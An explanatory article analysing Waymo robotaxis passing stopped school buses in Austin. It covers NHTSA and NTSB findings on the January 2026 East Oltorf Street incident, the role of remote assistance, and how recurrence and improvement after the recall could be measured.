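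NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after the software fix, but we can't tell how large that majority is. The blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), by Bot Mutiny, reports that the filing keeps the total confidential and lists only eight citations from Austin. The Reuters story *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), published in The Straits Times, still gives 19 for Austin, the figure in the district's letter a year earlier.

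Part of the confusion may come from different definitions of "the school-bus problem", since NHTSA, the district and Waymo could each give a correct number and those numbers could still differ. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 3 December, NHTSA asked about every alleged case in which a car passed a bus that was loading, unloading or just starting to extend its stop arm. The district counts illegal passes of its own buses, and Waymo's recall report counts citations with one particular cause.

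### The bus on East Oltorf Street

The best-documented violation after the fix happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

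Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance worker, who advises the cars from a distance. Another car passed in the lane next to the Waymo. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

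The NTSB published this account on 3 March as preliminary and had not determined the probable cause. Two days later, the trade publication School Bus Fleet ran *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the article says that the investigation is continuing.

The worker's answer was wrong, but the reason is unclear. The NTSB does not describe what the worker could see. The question also combined two questions, so "No" could have meant either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The software may also have had a problem, since it needed a worker to assess a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo was working with the district on tests to better understand the buses' lighting patterns.

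### Whether the failure recurred

Whether the 12 January incident counts as a repeat depends on how we group failures and on whether "the system" means Waymo's software alone or also includes the remote staff.

| Grouping | Software alone | Software and remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Recurred | Recurred |
| Causal | The recalled fault apparently did not recur | Unknown, because a wrong remote answer may have caused an earlier violation |
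| Repair | Did not recur if the repair is the November update; may have recurred if it is a stricter rule about stop arms | The same, but recurred if the repair is to stay off the road in school hours |

To a bystander, the January car did what others had done in the autumn. It stopped for a school bus and then drove past the extended stop arm. Even Waymo's recall report begins its description of the defect with cars that stopped and then "would proceed again" too early, which fits the January car. The software was still driving, because NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice. Waymo could object that the software behaved correctly by asking for help and following the answer, but surface grouping ignores why a car drove on.

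According to the recall report, the fault occurred because cars determined that they were in the bus's way. Nothing in NTSB's account suggests that the January car made that determination. It waited, and moved only after the worker's reply. The recalled fault therefore seems not to have recurred, though NTSB could still find that it played some part.

If the remote staff are part of the system, a wrong answer from them is a system fault too. The January incident was then a repeat if a wrong answer had already sent a car past a stopped school bus in the autumn. This is possible, because the recalled fault may not explain at least seven of the Austin violations. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo what part remote assistance played in each incident, and a full answer would show whether this had happened.

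Grouping failures by repair doesn't give a single answer either, because the result depends on which repair is considered. The January car presumably had the November update, since Waymo says it updated every affected vehicle, but the update did not prevent the violation. By that repair, the January failure differs from those the recalled fault caused. But a rule that the car must never move while its software detects an extended stop arm, whatever a remote worker says, might have prevented both kinds of failure, if the software could recognise the arm reliably.

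Counting the remote staff as part of the system makes other repairs possible. Waymo could require a second worker to confirm every "No". This would probably have prevented the January violation, but not the autumn ones in which, on Waymo's account, the car made the decision without remote staff. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school hours, which would have covered the January violation, at 7:55 in the morning, and most school bus journeys in the autumn. But this repair, like withdrawing the Therac-25, is so broad that it would group together almost all failures around school buses.

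Two days later, another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus that was serving a route for children with special needs. NTSB's preliminary account gives no details of what the car or any remote worker did, so for now we can classify the event only by how it looked.

Counting only the software's errors makes sense for deciding whether the recalled fault has returned, and it helps engineers see what to repair next, but it would be a poor basis for reassuring parents. Waymo could have its cars consult a remote worker at every stopped school bus and blame the worker for each wrong answer. The software would then have a perfect record however many buses the cars passed. NHTSA avoided this problem in its letter by defining the system to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the automated driving.

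### What Waymo's record since March could show

Waymo said in response to the recall query that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. This is compatible with NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix, because those incidents could all have happened before the end of March. But the lack of citations since then can't show that the November update worked, because those incidents came after it. Waymo may have since changed the software again, given its remote staff new instructions or sent its cars along different streets.

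To judge whether the cars improved, we would need to know how often they met a stopped school bus. In the invented figures below, 30 of 50 violations come after the fix in both cases:

| Period | Stopped buses encountered | Violations | Violations per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 10,000 | 20 | 2 |
| After the fix, if the cars meet many more buses | 60,000 | 30 | 0.5 |
| After the fix, if the number stays the same | 10,000 | 30 | 3 |

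The first case would be a large improvement and the second a deterioration, but NHTSA could say in both cases that most incidents came after the remedy. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's statement about citations doesn't include that number.

Counting weeks instead of encounters can mislead because of the school holidays. In the eight weeks or so between the district's letter and the middle of January, the Austin total rose from 19 to 24. At the old rate of 1.5 a week we would expect 12 new violations in eight weeks, and the chance of five or fewer would be only about 2%, so the cars seem to have improved. But if the schools were closed for three of those weeks, we would expect only 7.5, and the chance of five or fewer is about 24%. The same five violations are then weak evidence of improvement. (Some of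 them may also have happened before the letter and come to light later.)

The period since March is long enough to be more informative, even excluding the summer. Schools were open for perhaps 20 of the roughly 32 weeks from the end of March to early November 2026. At the old rate, Austin alone would have had about 30 violations in that time, and the chance of none would be negligible. If Waymo's statement is accurate and its cars met Austin's school buses as often as before, something must have improved.

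Both conditions need checking. A car that avoids streets near schools will meet fewer school buses. This may make children safer, but it doesn't show what the car would do if it met one.

The number of citations also depends on how many buses have cameras. Austin has had them on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News. If Waymo moved half of its Austin cars to a city with just as many school buses but cameras on only one in ten, and the cars drove exactly as before, the expected number of citations would fall from 30 to about 16. Citations can also miss violations that Waymo knows about. The company's own monitoring detected the first event it attributes to the recalled fault, and that event led to no citation.

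Testing Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers requires the same kind of figure for people. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Humans commit the vast majority of them, but they also account for the vast majority of the city's traffic. Waymo's cars could also be better than human drivers and still keep passing stopped buses illegally. On East Oltorf Street, one of the six vehicles that broke the law was Waymo's.

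A better test would start from the cars' own recordings, which don't depend on whether a bus has a camera. Reviewers from outside Waymo could take a random sample of encounters with stopped school buses from before the November update, between the update and March, and since March, and identify the violations without knowing which period each encounter came from. The definition of a recurrence, set in advance, would have to include passes that a remote worker approved. For each violation, Waymo's logs should show which software the car was running and what the remote worker, if any, had told it. The reviewers could then count returns of the recalled fault separately from violations with other causes.
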